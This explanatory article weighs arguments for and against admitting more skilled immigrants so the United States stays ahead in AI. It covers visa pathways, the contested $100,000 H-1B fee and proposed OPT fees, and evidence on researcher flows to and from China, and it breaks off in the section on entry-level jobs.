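# Should the United States Admit More Skilled Immigrants to Stay Ahead in AI?

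## Who America's AI researchers are and how the visa rules treat them

People born abroad do a large share of the research behind American artificial intelligence, and most of them first came to the country as students. Expansionists want the United States to admit more skilled immigrants and let more of them stay, arguing that the country with the best researchers will lead in AI. They include many technology leaders, the universities and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organization that works on innovation policy. Restrictionists want fewer skilled immigrants and argue that employers use foreign graduates to avoid hiring Americans. Labor groups object most to visas that leave a worker dependent on one employer, and some security specialists fear that researchers from China will take know-how home.

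### From student visa to green card

A young engineer from Bangalore who is admitted to a master's program in machine learning at an American university will need four permissions in turn to build a career in the United States. Many of her classmates will drop out at each step. *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (Neufeld 2026) has the most convenient set of numbers for this path. Neufeld, IFP's director of immigration policy, gave the testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in March. He takes a side in this debate, and several of the figures come from papers he wrote or co-wrote.

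Most international students come to the United States on an F-1 visa. Between 350,000 and 400,000 new students do so in a typical year, though new international enrollment fell by 17% in fall 2025. Neufeld calls the F-1 the front door for the world's talent, and more than 70% of the immigrant founders of leading American AI startups first arrived on student visas. Yet to get the visa, applicants must persuade a consular officer that they intend to go home after their studies.

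After graduating, a student on an F-1 visa can apply for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets her work for one year, or for three if she studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). An official at her university must first enter a recommendation in a federal database. About 54% of all F-1 graduates and 64% of those with STEM degrees go on to OPT. Most of the others leave the country without having held an American job.

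An employer that wants to keep her longer will usually request an H-1B, the main temporary visa for graduate-level work. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with American master's degrees or doctorates, according to the Department of Homeland Security's proposed regulation *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). In 2025 employers submitted more than 358,000 registrations for these 85,000 places, and the government selected among them at random. The draw is held once a year, so a STEM graduate with three years of OPT can usually enter it more than once. This helps explain why 52% of STEM OPT participants eventually get an H-1B, even though there was only about one place for every four registrations. Among all international graduates, about one in four get one, according to Neufeld.

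Universities, nonprofit and government research organizations, and similar institutions are exempt from the H-1B cap, so they can hire any number of H-1B workers at any time without going through the lottery. The exemption helps new PhDs who want to become professors, but those who would rather join a startup face a risk they could avoid by working at a university. Neufeld cites research in which 7% of foreign-born PhDs worked in research and development at startups, compared with 16% of those born in the United States, and blames visa rules for the difference. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since the two groups may also differ in savings, family obligations or willingness to take risks, but the rules do give PhDs who need a visa a reason to avoid startups.

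The last permission is the green card, or permanent residence, which means its holder no longer depends on one employer. The government issues only about 120,000 employment-based green cards a year, and fewer than half go to the workers themselves because spouses and children count toward the total. Officials issue them in order of application, regardless of how good the applicant is. The law also limits any single country to about 7% of the total in most circumstances, so an Indian or Chinese researcher can wait many years longer than a Dane with the same job. More than a million approved petitions are now waiting for a green card number. The engineer can normally hold H-1B status for six years, but can extend it while she waits for a green card. A 2018 study that Neufeld cites found that each additional year of waiting lowers the share of new PhDs who stay in the country by more than five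 percentage points.

The strongest candidates can avoid the H-1B cap by getting an O-1A, an uncapped temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in science, business and similar fields. An applicant needs either a major international prize or evidence for at least three of eight criteria, including published work, judging the work of others, original contributions and high pay. A researcher who has well-cited papers and has reviewed for conferences may well qualify, but a bright 24-year-old with a new master's degree usually won't. It is hard to tell at that age which graduates will prove extraordinary.

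### Where the researchers come from

Visa records sort people by occupation and employer, with no category for AI research. Analysts who want to know where AI researchers come from therefore start with the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference that rejects most submitted papers. They sample the accepted papers, look up each author's education and current employer, and use the country of the author's first university degree as a proxy for country of origin.

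MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, first used this approach on the 2019 conference. Among authors working at American institutions that year, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. In The Economist's later sample of 600 papers from 2025, the two countries accounted for about 35% each. The share with first degrees from all other countries fell from roughly 40% to 30%. Differences in sampling may explain some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain the finding that close to two-thirds of these authors took their first degree outside the United States.

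Using the country of a researcher's first degree to infer birthplace probably understates the foreign-born share. A researcher who left Shanghai at eighteen for college in Boston counts as American, and so does one who moved from Delhi to New Jersey at six. Errors in the other direction are rarer, because few Americans go to China for a bachelor's degree.

A larger weakness is that frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, publish little of their research, so a conference sample leans toward universities and the companies that still let their staff write papers. The Economist also looked at 483 contributors to GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and found that 15% had a Chinese degree. That is less than half the 35% share at NeurIPS, but still about one contributor in seven. The two groups are hardly comparable, since GPT-5 is one company's commercial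 product and its contributors can include engineers and others who would never submit a conference paper. Nobody has a good figure for the frontier laboratories as a group, and it would be unwise to apply the 35% to them. Much of the security argument depends on a separate question, which is how many Chinese researchers stay.

### Biden's order and Trump's proclamation

Congress set the main caps in 1990 and has barely changed them since. Only Congress can raise them, so recent presidents have worked through orders and regulations. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safety and use of AI, which included a section on attracting talent. Biden told the State Department and DHS to speed up visas for people coming to study or work on AI, and to consider letting more of them renew a visa without leaving the country. He also told DHS to clarify the rules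 for people of extraordinary ability and to finish revising the H-1B regulations. He told the Labor Department to ask the public whether AI jobs belonged on Schedule A, a list of occupations for which employers can sponsor a green card without the usual test of the American labor market.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Agencies no longer had to finish the work it required, including the Schedule A idea, on which the Labor Department had only collected comments. Regulations that agencies had already completed remained in force, because revoking an order does not repeal them. These included the H-1B revision, which took effect on January 17 and loosened the test for cap-exempt research organizations.

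Trump's supporters quarreled in public over the H-1B at the end of 2024. The administration made its first big move on the visa on September 19, 2025, when Trump signed Proclamation 10973, which ordered a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B workers. The employer owes it once, on a petition filed on or after September 21, 2025 for someone who would collect the visa at a consulate abroad. Barnes & Thornburg's *US Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* explains that the payment does not apply to people already in the country who change status or extend a stay, unless U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) finds them ineligible to do so.

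The $100,000 fee would therefore not apply to the engineer from Bangalore, who would move from F-1 to H-1B status inside the United States, but it would apply to an equally skilled friend hired directly from India. Neufeld, who is critical of the policy, acknowledges that it has not affected the student route. He sees the harm at universities, research hospitals and national laboratories, which are exempt from the cap but not from the fee. Between 2017 and 2022, cap-exempt employers recruited 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians from abroad, and Neufeld thinks the fee would probably have kept them out. His estimate assumes that hardly any of those employers would have paid the fee, which seems fair for postdoctoral researchers whose salaries are well below $100,000.

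### The $100,000 fee in court

In December 2025, a federal district court in Washington rejected a challenge to the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. It held that the fee fell within the president's authority over the entry of foreigners. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in a Massachusetts suit brought by twenty states, led by California (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He concluded that the fee worked as a tax, and that the president's power under the immigration statute to restrict entry does not include a power to tax. He also found that the agencies had put the fee into effect without following federal rulemaking requirements (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds*, 2026).

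USCIS kept collecting the fee for some weeks while the government appealed. On July 24, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling, according to the Reuters report *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). The judges found that the government had not shown that it was likely to win its appeal, or that the states would not be substantially harmed if collection resumed.

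Trump extended the policy anyway. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), a new proclamation dated September 18, keeps the fee requirement in place through September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). People in the country on student visas remain exempt, Reuters reported in Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). In late September a second federal judge blocked the fee, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026).

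Under the latest reported court orders, nobody has to pay the $100,000 fee now, but this relief is provisional. The First Circuit has yet to decide the appeal, which Brown Immigration Law expects to run into 2027, according to its *Stay Permitting Collection of the $100K H-1B Fee Denied by First Circuit*. The Washington case is before another appeals court, and if the two courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to settle it. DHS has said it will resume collecting the fee if Sorokin's order is no longer in force.

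In August 2026, DHS proposed a second charge on a different legal basis. The fee would be $103,265 for every H-1B petition subject to the cap, whether the worker is in the United States or abroad. Cap-exempt employers would not pay it, so the burden would shift from universities that recruit abroad to companies that hire foreign graduates in the United States. DHS calculated the fee by taking $8.78 billion in costs from several agencies that handle legal immigration, dividing by 85,000 petitions and rounding to the nearest five dollars. For comparison, USCIS's total funding in fiscal year 2025 was $7.4 billion.

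DHS defends the amount by saying that these employers can afford it. Median pay for approved H-1B workers was $133,000 in fiscal year 2025, or $798,000 over the usual six years. DHS concedes that it has never before used one group of applicants' greater ability to pay as a reason to charge them for another program's costs. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that DHS expects fewer registrations but still enough to fill all 85,000 places. That is possible, since there were more than 358,000 registrations in 2025, but nobody has tested demand at such a price. An immigration lawyer told AIP that the proposal includes no refund for employers whose petitions fail. If both charges were in force together, an employer hiring from abroad under the cap would owe more than $200,000 for one worker.

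### The weighted lottery and the limit on student stays

Since February 27, 2026, DHS has weighted the H-1B lottery in favor of workers at higher wage levels within each occupation. The Labor Department divides the pay for each occupation and area into four levels. DHS enters a worker four times if the offered salary reaches the top level, and once if it is at the bottom level.

Neufeld argues that this is a poor way to favor talent, because the wage levels compare a worker only with others in the same occupation, and within an occupation they mostly follow seniority. A mid-career acupuncturist on $68,000 gets better odds than a pediatric surgeon on $260,000 who is just starting out. New graduates lose out to experienced workers, including the older staff whom outsourcing firms typically sponsor. The effect on AI is likely to be uneven. A leading laboratory that offers a new PhD several times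 the going rate for computer scientists will easily reach the top level, but a startup that pays partly in shares will not, nor will a hospital that hires an engineer at an entry-level salary to build diagnostic software.

A second regulation affects students. The government used to admit F-1 students for "duration of status," meaning as long as they kept up their studies or authorized training. On July 17, 2026, DHS published a final rule ending this practice, and Nixon Peabody's *DHS finalizes rule replacing Duration of Status* (2026) gives September 15, 2026 as its effective date. Under the new rule, students may stay until the end of their program, up to a maximum of four years, plus 30 days to depart or find another status. Anyone who needs longer must apply to USCIS for an extension or leave and seek readmission, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt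 Employment* (2026).

Four years is enough for a bachelor's or a master's degree but not for most American doctorates in computer science, which commonly take five years or more. The students closest to research are therefore the most likely to need an extension in the middle of their work. Officials have discretion over these requests, which Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean for international students* stresses in arguing that the change could hurt American companies. Graduates may also have to apply twice instead of once, first for OPT and then for permission to remain while they do it. Morgan Lewis warns employers that this could delay start dates. DHS kept the "cap-gap" protection, which lets a graduate with a pending H-1B stay after OPT runs out until the new status begins.

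### A fee on Optional Practical Training

The measure that would most directly affect the student route is still a proposal. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published on October 8, 2026, would set a fee of $70,000 for each F-1 student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. The university would owe the money, according to Ma and Hollingsworth's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work*. It would have to pay before its official could enter the recommendation that every OPT application needs.

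Three years of OPT for the engineer from Bangalore would cost her university $100,000. A summer internship during her degree could add another charge, because students can also use OPT before they graduate. If the $103,265 fee also came into force, the government would charge more than $200,000 in total for her to go from university to an H-1B, with the university and her employer each paying about half. A university might try to pass its share on to students or their employers, or stop recommending students for OPT.

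DHS gives fraud as its main reason for the proposed fee on Optional Practical Training. It has called the program a "magnet for fraud" (quoted in de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes $70K Fee for International Students to Work in U.S*), and it also wants to protect American workers from what it regards as cheap foreign labor. The Chamber of Commerce accepts that DHS has documented serious misconduct. But it objects that a flat fee falls almost entirely on students, schools and employers who have done nothing wrong, and that the revenue would not go to the fraud controls DHS cites to justify the fee (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*).

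Shen also makes a legal argument similar to the one that succeeded in Massachusetts. The immigration statute lets DHS recover the cost of the services it provides, but the department used the H-1B charges as its benchmark for the $70,000 and $30,000 amounts rather than tying them to any such cost. The Chamber therefore considers the payment a tax that Congress never authorized. Sorokin's ruling does not settle the point because it concerned a president's power over entry, while DHS is relying on its power to make regulations. The 30-day public comment period on the fee ended in early November. DHS must consider the comments before issuing a final rule, and Ma and Hollingsworth noted that lawsuits from universities or business associations could then delay it.

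## The case for admitting more AI talent

Expansionists argue that progress in AI depends on a fairly small number of very able researchers and engineers, many of whom come from abroad. They say American rules turn some of these people away, to the benefit of rival countries.

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence treated immigration as a matter of national security. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards, giving a green card to every foreign student who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, and creating new visas for entrepreneurs and for experts in emerging technologies. It also recommended making it easier for AI researchers to qualify for the O-1 visa. Congress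 has not changed the green card limits.

### How many researchers leave, and why

Much of the evidence that the United States loses researchers because of its visa rules comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2020 it published a survey of people with AI doctorates. A third of those who had left the country called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision, according to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025).

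However, CSET separately estimated that 77% of foreign science and engineering PhDs stay. If the other 23% leave, and visas are a major factor for a third of them, the rules help drive away about 8% of each class of foreign graduates. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies covered different groups and a constraint can be highly relevant without being decisive. The stay-rate data are also old, from 2017.

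Newer figures look similar. By a federal estimate, about three-quarters of the foreign students who earned science doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, gives a stay rate of up to 80% for people who earned doctorates between 2012 and 2021, but he thinks it is probably optimistic because more of them leave over time. Only 43% of graduates with master's degrees and 18% of those with bachelor's degrees stay. An AI company that needs engineers as well as research scientists has reason to care about keeping these graduates as well as those with doctorates.

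A survey of people who left also omits those who never came. Neufeld cites a study by the economists Takao Kato and Chad Sparber of the cut in the annual H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in the early 2000s. Trade agreements gave citizens of a few countries a way around the cap, so Kato and Sparber could compare them with citizens of other countries. Where the cap applied, the average SAT score of prospective students fell by 10 to 20 points because fewer high scorers applied. The drop is modest and concerns college applicants, not doctoral students. Still, the comparison group makes the study better evidence than a survey would be that visa rules deter able people. The study also suggests that the most able are the most likely to look elsewhere.

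### What the Institute for Progress proposes

IFP has the most detailed plan for changing the rules, and it says the administration could carry out much of it without Congress. One proposal revives the idea of adding AI jobs to Schedule A. In the 1960s the list included engineers and people with science doctorates, but today it covers only nurses and physical therapists. Adding AI jobs would spare employers months of paperwork for each green card. It would not create more green cards, so an AI researcher who got one sooner would displace someone else in the queue.

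IFP wants the government to "recapture" more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized in past years but agencies never issued. That is about two and a half years' worth at the current rate, and more than a million approved petitions are waiting. IFP believes the administration can do this without Congress. The recaptures of 2000 and 2005 both took acts of Congress, so an attempt by executive order would probably be challenged in court.

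IFP asks for two smaller changes to the O-1A. First, it wants the rules to state that an O-1A holder may hope to stay permanently, because consular officers have refused visas to startup founders who could not show that they meant to go home eventually. Second, it would let the holder's spouse work. A researcher choosing between San Francisco and London may well care about her spouse's right to work as much as about her own visa.

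IFP also wants the government to recruit researchers directly. It calls the plan Project Paperclip 2.0, after the program that brought German rocket scientists to America following the Second World War. The Defense Department would identify the world's best AI researchers, including people at Chinese laboratories, and try to hire them. In his testimony to Congress, Neufeld proposed an Office of Talent Assessment to run such a search with help from the intelligence agencies. It would have 80 green cards a year for the people it chose, plus more for their families. Eighty people is a tiny number compared with total immigration, but they could matter a good deal in AI, where a few researchers have an outsized effect.

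The proposal with the largest claimed benefit is to give H-1Bs to the highest-paid applicants. The weighted lottery instead gives applicants more entries if their wage level is higher for their occupation. In Neufeld's example, a surgeon earning $260,000 is at the lowest wage level for surgeons and gets one entry, while an acupuncturist earning $68,000 is at the third level for acupuncturists and gets three. Ranking applicants by salary would put the surgeon far ahead.

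Neufeld's simulations suggest that ranking applicants by pay would raise the program's economic value by 88% over ten years and add more than $1 trillion to output, without adding visas. A gain that large is plausible on his assumptions. In 2023, workers chosen at random earned 38% less on average than the best-paid 85,000 in the same pool, so choosing the best-paid would have raised average pay by about 60%. But the estimate treats pay as a measure of what a worker contributes. Pay is a reasonably good measure for an engineer at a large AI company, but a bad one for a founder who takes most of her compensation in shares. A 24-year-old with a new master's degree would also find it hard to compete with experienced staff, and Neufeld criticizes the weighted lottery for the same bias toward seniority.

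Expansionists disagree about some proposals. Neufeld cautiously supports the commission's proposal to give every STEM PhD a green card, but he opposes extending it to lower degrees because weak colleges could then use their degrees to sell residency. He says Britain and Canada have both had similar problems. He also opposes simply abolishing the limit on each country's share of green cards. Indian applicants would benefit, but the Congressional Research Service projected that the wait in one main category would grow from one year to 37 years for people from most other countries.

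### Counting founders

Expansionists often say that immigrants founded most of America's top AI startups, a claim that rests on two counts. CSET found that 66% of the 50 American companies on Forbes's 2019 list of promising AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. In 2025, Neufeld and his colleague Lindsay Milliken did another count for IFP and got 60%. The difference does not show a decline, since the companies on such lists change from year to year.

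Both counts are probably sound, but they are easy to misread because they include any company with at least one immigrant among its founders. If a typical startup has three founders and 30% of all founders are immigrants, about 66% of startups (1 − 0.7³) will have at least one immigrant founder. CSET's result could therefore hold even if a large majority of founders were born in America.

Founder counts show that immigrants are common at the top of the industry, but not what would have happened without them. Some of these companies would have started anyway with a different cofounder, and others would not exist. The counts are also weak evidence about the next 10,000 people a looser policy would admit, who may be less exceptional than those admitted under the present system.

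### Companies, universities and a common funder

Technology leaders want foreign engineers but disagree about what employers should pay to hire them. When Trump's supporters argued over the H-1B in December 2024, Elon Musk defended skilled immigration, then called the program broken and suggested raising the minimum salary and adding a yearly charge. After Trump ordered the $100,000 fee, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings called it a great solution, saying employers would reserve the visa for very valuable jobs, which would make the lottery unnecessary. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he liked the idea of financial incentives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told his staff that the company would keep sponsoring visas and cover the cost.

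Hastings was describing a different fee from the one that took effect. The $100,000 fee could not have replaced the lottery because it exempts people already in the country, who account for most H-1B petitions. Nvidia can also be more relaxed about such a charge than a startup with twelve employees can. A large company may benefit if smaller rivals can no longer afford to hire from abroad.

Universities have opposed the fee from the start. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research institutions, joined the Chamber of Commerce in the unsuccessful lawsuit against it in Washington. Universities recruit many postdoctoral researchers directly from abroad and depend on tuition from foreign students, whose numbers are falling.

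The number of new international students fell by 18% in the 2025/26 academic year, and the number of master's students fell by 22%, according to the Institute of International Education's summary of its 2026 *Open Doors* report. The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34%. But the number of doctoral students, the group closest to AI research, rose by 3%, though a doctorate takes so long that a drop in new admissions would take years to show fully in that total.

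This fall looks worse. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that IIE's preliminary survey of about 800 institutions found total international enrollment down 9% and graduate enrollment down 15%. The number of people on OPT fell by 6%, the first drop in five years. Of the institutions that responded, 88% blamed problems with visa applications, 70% blamed travel restrictions, and 45% mentioned cost. Nearly all (95%) expected students to look elsewhere if the government limited OPT. Colleges have an interest in giving that answer, but they also talk to the applicants.

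Established researchers are coming in smaller numbers too. Stanford's annual AI report found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Fortune (2026). More scholars still arrive than leave. The decline spans three presidential terms and a pandemic, so no single visa policy can explain all of it.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded much of the research on the expansionist side. The grantmaker, backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $55 million to launch CSET in 2019 and has also funded IFP. It treats skilled immigration as part of innovation policy, reasoning that talented people discover more in places with better institutions and that everyone can then use their discoveries. The shared funding doesn't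 make CSET's figures wrong, and federal data on stay rates agree with them. But when IFP cites CSET, the two are not wholly independent sources.

### Do rivals gain what the United States loses?

Neufeld cites the loss of Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who studied at Caltech and MIT, could not get a green card and went home. His later work on error-correcting codes became a basis for the 5G technology of the Chinese company Huawei. The case is good evidence that the green card rule is bad, but weaker evidence that it helps rivals. Arikan did not move to China, and Huawei's engineers built on his published research, which they could have read even if he had stayed in the United States.

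China is trying to recruit talent. It began with Chinese scientists living abroad, through the Thousand Talents Plan and its successor, Qiming. In 2021 President Xi Jinping set the goal of competing with the United States for the world's talent by 2035. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers, who can apply without an employer's sponsorship, unlike H-1B applicants.

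Few foreign AI researchers have moved to China. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey, according to a study by Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The New York Times reported the figure in an article that The Straits Times ran as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Most people in the data chose where to study or work years ago, so the effects of recent American visa restrictions may not yet be visible, as Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes. The effects of China's K visa may not be visible yet either.

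China has done much better at keeping its own researchers. A Carnegie China study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). In 2022, the figures were 27% and 46%.

American visa rules can explain only part of this reversal, because China was also producing more researchers. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 46% in 2022 to 57% in 2025. Few foreigners work in China, so nearly all the authors there must have taken their first degrees there. This implies that China kept roughly 59% of its researchers in 2022 and 71% in 2025. If it had kept only 59% in 2025, its share of all authors would still have grown to about a third. So roughly half of China's gain would have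 happened regardless of American policy. The other half came from more researchers staying in China, for which Ma and Yang point to both jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. They do not say how much each contributed.

Chinese AI researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 100 Chinese scientists at American institutions who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, to see whether the United States was training researchers who would go on to work for its main rival. KrASIA reported that by 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere.

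The few who return can still matter. Zhilin Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went home to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*. No one knows whether a green card would have kept him in Pittsburgh. The Chinese company DeepSeek relies less on returnees. Hoover Institution researchers studied the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back, but that is to be expected in a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers.

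Canada and Britain compete more openly for people frustrated by the American immigration system. Canada offered 10,000 places to skilled workers stuck in the American backlog, and applicants claimed them all within 48 hours. Britain has a Global Talent visa and another for recent graduates of top universities. These programs show that demand exists, but they have shown little sign so far of shifting the balance in AI research. Oxford dropped out of the top workplaces in the Carnegie China ranking, while two universities in Singapore moved into the top 20.

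When researchers go to Toronto instead of Seattle, the United States loses, and perhaps science does too. Neufeld cites a study which found that migrant mathematicians of equal ability were two to three times as productive in the United States as in Canada. But Canada is an ally, and an Indian engineer who gives up waiting for a green card is much more likely to go there or back to India than to China. The argument that turning researchers away helps rivals is strongest for Chinese researchers, whom security hawks most want to keep out.

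### Will researchers still matter?

A newer objection is that AI itself will make skilled immigration unnecessary. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, argued at Davos in January 2026 that AI would leave enough work for a country's own citizens, particularly those with vocational training, and that large-scale immigration was therefore hard to justify. He made an exception for people with very specialized skills. That exception clearly covers leading AI researchers, so his argument applies more to the ordinary programmers who receive many H-1B visas.

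The objection is harder to answer when it concerns AI research itself. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even so, if the share keeps rising at a similar pace, a laboratory may soon need far fewer researchers than expansionists assume. Neufeld did not address this possibility in his March testimony.

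Expansionists reasonably reply that automation may make the best people more valuable. Someone has to choose the problems, notice when a result is wrong and decide whether a model is safe to release. A researcher who directs a hundred AI agents has more influence on the outcome than one who writes all her own code, so it matters more which country she works in. Nobody yet knows how long this will remain true.

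A student who starts a doctorate in fall 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or later, when research may look completely different. An experienced researcher who gets an O-1A next spring can contribute that summer. The faster AI takes over research, the stronger the case for IFP's targeted measures, such as the O-1A changes and direct recruitment, over a general expansion of student numbers whose benefits would come in the 2030s.

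## The case against, and what economists have found about jobs and innovation

Most opponents of skilled immigration object to the H-1B program, which admits far more people than there are top AI researchers, and they doubt that the typical visa holder is exceptional. Few of them want to turn away the world's best AI researchers.

### Ordinary workers at lower pay

The Center for Immigration Studies (CIS), a Washington research organization that favors less immigration, bases its case on pay. *Elon Musk Is Right about H-1Bs* (Fishman, 2025) reports that employers promised new H-1B workers in computer jobs an average of $99,000 in 2023. The average American software developer earned $132,270 that year, and new graduates with American master's degrees in computing started at about $114,000. Fishman concludes that employers use the visa to hire cheap workers rather than the best and brightest.

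The comparison with all developers overstates the gap, because it compares new hires with people who have decades of experience. The comparison with new graduates is fairer, though it ignores where people work and what exactly they do. Fishman also cites a DHS finding that about 85% of H-1B petitions in fiscal years 2018 and 2019 were at the two lowest of the four wage levels, both below the local median for the occupation. But these levels mostly track seniority. George Borjas, a Harvard economist whose work restrictionists often cite, calls them a very poor proxy for skill (Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*).

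Restrictionists also say the program discourages Americans from entering the field. Most employers can sponsor an H-1B worker without first looking for an American, and in most cases they can legally lay off Americans and hire H-1B workers instead. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sees this as unfair competition for American graduates (Hankinson 2025: *The H-1B Visa Needs Drastic Reform to Put Americans First*). The Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), which lobbies for lower immigration, backs a bill that would end OPT and give H-1Bs to the highest bidders, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2025).

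Restrictionists say the few exceptional people don't need the H-1B. Musk had said that bringing in the top 0.1% of engineers was essential for America to keep winning. At a CIS panel in January 2025, the Rutgers labor scholar Hal Salzman put this at 130 to 309 new hires a year (Salzman (2025), in *High Skill Guestworker Visas*). The uncapped O-1A, which Neufeld notes already admits about 10,000 people a year, could easily take them all.

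This works for researchers who already have a strong record, but most new graduates need another visa while they build one. If a country admitted only top researchers with proven records, it would have to persuade them to leave the countries where they had established themselves.

Fishman would set a minimum salary at the local average for each occupation, perhaps with a lower floor for recent graduates of American universities, and then give visas to the workers with the highest offers. IFP, on the other side of the debate, also wants to rank applicants by pay. The two organizations disagree much more about how many people to admit than about how to choose them.

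### The quarrel of December 2024

On December 22, 2024, Trump named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born venture capitalist, as a White House adviser on AI. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked the appointment because Krishnan had called for lifting the country limits on green cards. The argument soon moved to the H-1B visa. Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had chosen to lead a cost-cutting effort with Musk, wrote that American culture had long "venerated mediocrity over excellence," which many Trump supporters took as an insult. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the visa a scam. Musk said it had brought in people who built SpaceX and Tesla and promised to "go to war" over it, but conceded a day later that the program was broken.

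Trump sided with Musk, telling the New York Post on December 28 that he had "been a believer in H-1B." Nine months later he ordered the $100,000 fee. In November 2025 he told Fox News that the country lacked people with certain talents and had to bring them in, but by the following September he was again saying that skilled foreign workers take Americans' jobs, according to PBS's *Trump says skilled foreign workers take jobs away from Americans* (2026).

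His officials have been no clearer. At an event in July 2025, someone asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent. Lawfare reported that he talked mostly about electricians and other workers who build data centers and proposed no changes to visas.

### Tied workers and outsourcing firms

The labor left objects more to the terms on which foreign workers are employed than to their number. An H-1B worker may change jobs, but the new employer has to file a new petition, and the move can disrupt a green card application. Borjas estimates that 9.4% of H-1B workers changed employers in fiscal year 2024, compared with 20% to 25% of similarly educated workers in a typical year. He points to research finding that noncompete agreements, which also make it harder to leave a job, lower pay by 4% to 14%.

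In a 2020 report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, Daniel Costa and Ron Hira found that 60% of H-1B jobs were certified at wage levels below the local median. In January 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders said the program's main function was to replace good American jobs with "low-wage indentured servants from abroad." "Indentured" is an exaggeration because H-1B workers can quit, but those who lose their jobs normally have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

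Outsourcing firms attract the most criticism. Companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services employ H-1B workers and supply them to clients. A client can then close its own computer department and hand the work to a contractor without sponsoring anyone. Disney and Southern California Edison, among others, reportedly laid off American staff and replaced them with H-1B workers. Fishman notes that Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's labor secretary, warned about such contractors as early as 1995.

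Congress responded in 1998 by requiring firms with a high share of H-1B workers to promise not to displace Americans. But it exempted jobs that paid at least $60,000 or went to people with master's degrees. It has never raised the $60,000 threshold, which is now low pay for a programmer.

Supporters of more skilled immigration dislike these firms too. Neufeld argues that the random lottery suited them, because a firm that wants any 500 programmers can submit thousands of names and hire whoever wins, while a laboratory that wants one particular researcher may lose her. In July 2026 the Labor Department announced an investigation into H-1B fraud, including coercive wage agreements, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

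To make it easier for H-1B workers to leave a job, CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* recommends tying them less closely to a single employer and giving them more time to find a new one. IEEE-USA, which represents American members of the world's largest engineering society, goes further and has long argued for more green cards and fewer H-1Bs. A foreign engineer with a green card can demand a raise or start a company, so employers would find it harder to use that engineer as cheap competition for Americans.

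### Fewer jobs for beginners

Opponents now add that AI is reducing the number of entry-level technology jobs. In July 2026 Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, complained that people who had been told to "learn how to code" were losing coding jobs to H-1B workers (Fox News' *Demand to end 'scam' visa program replacing American workers surges* (2026)).

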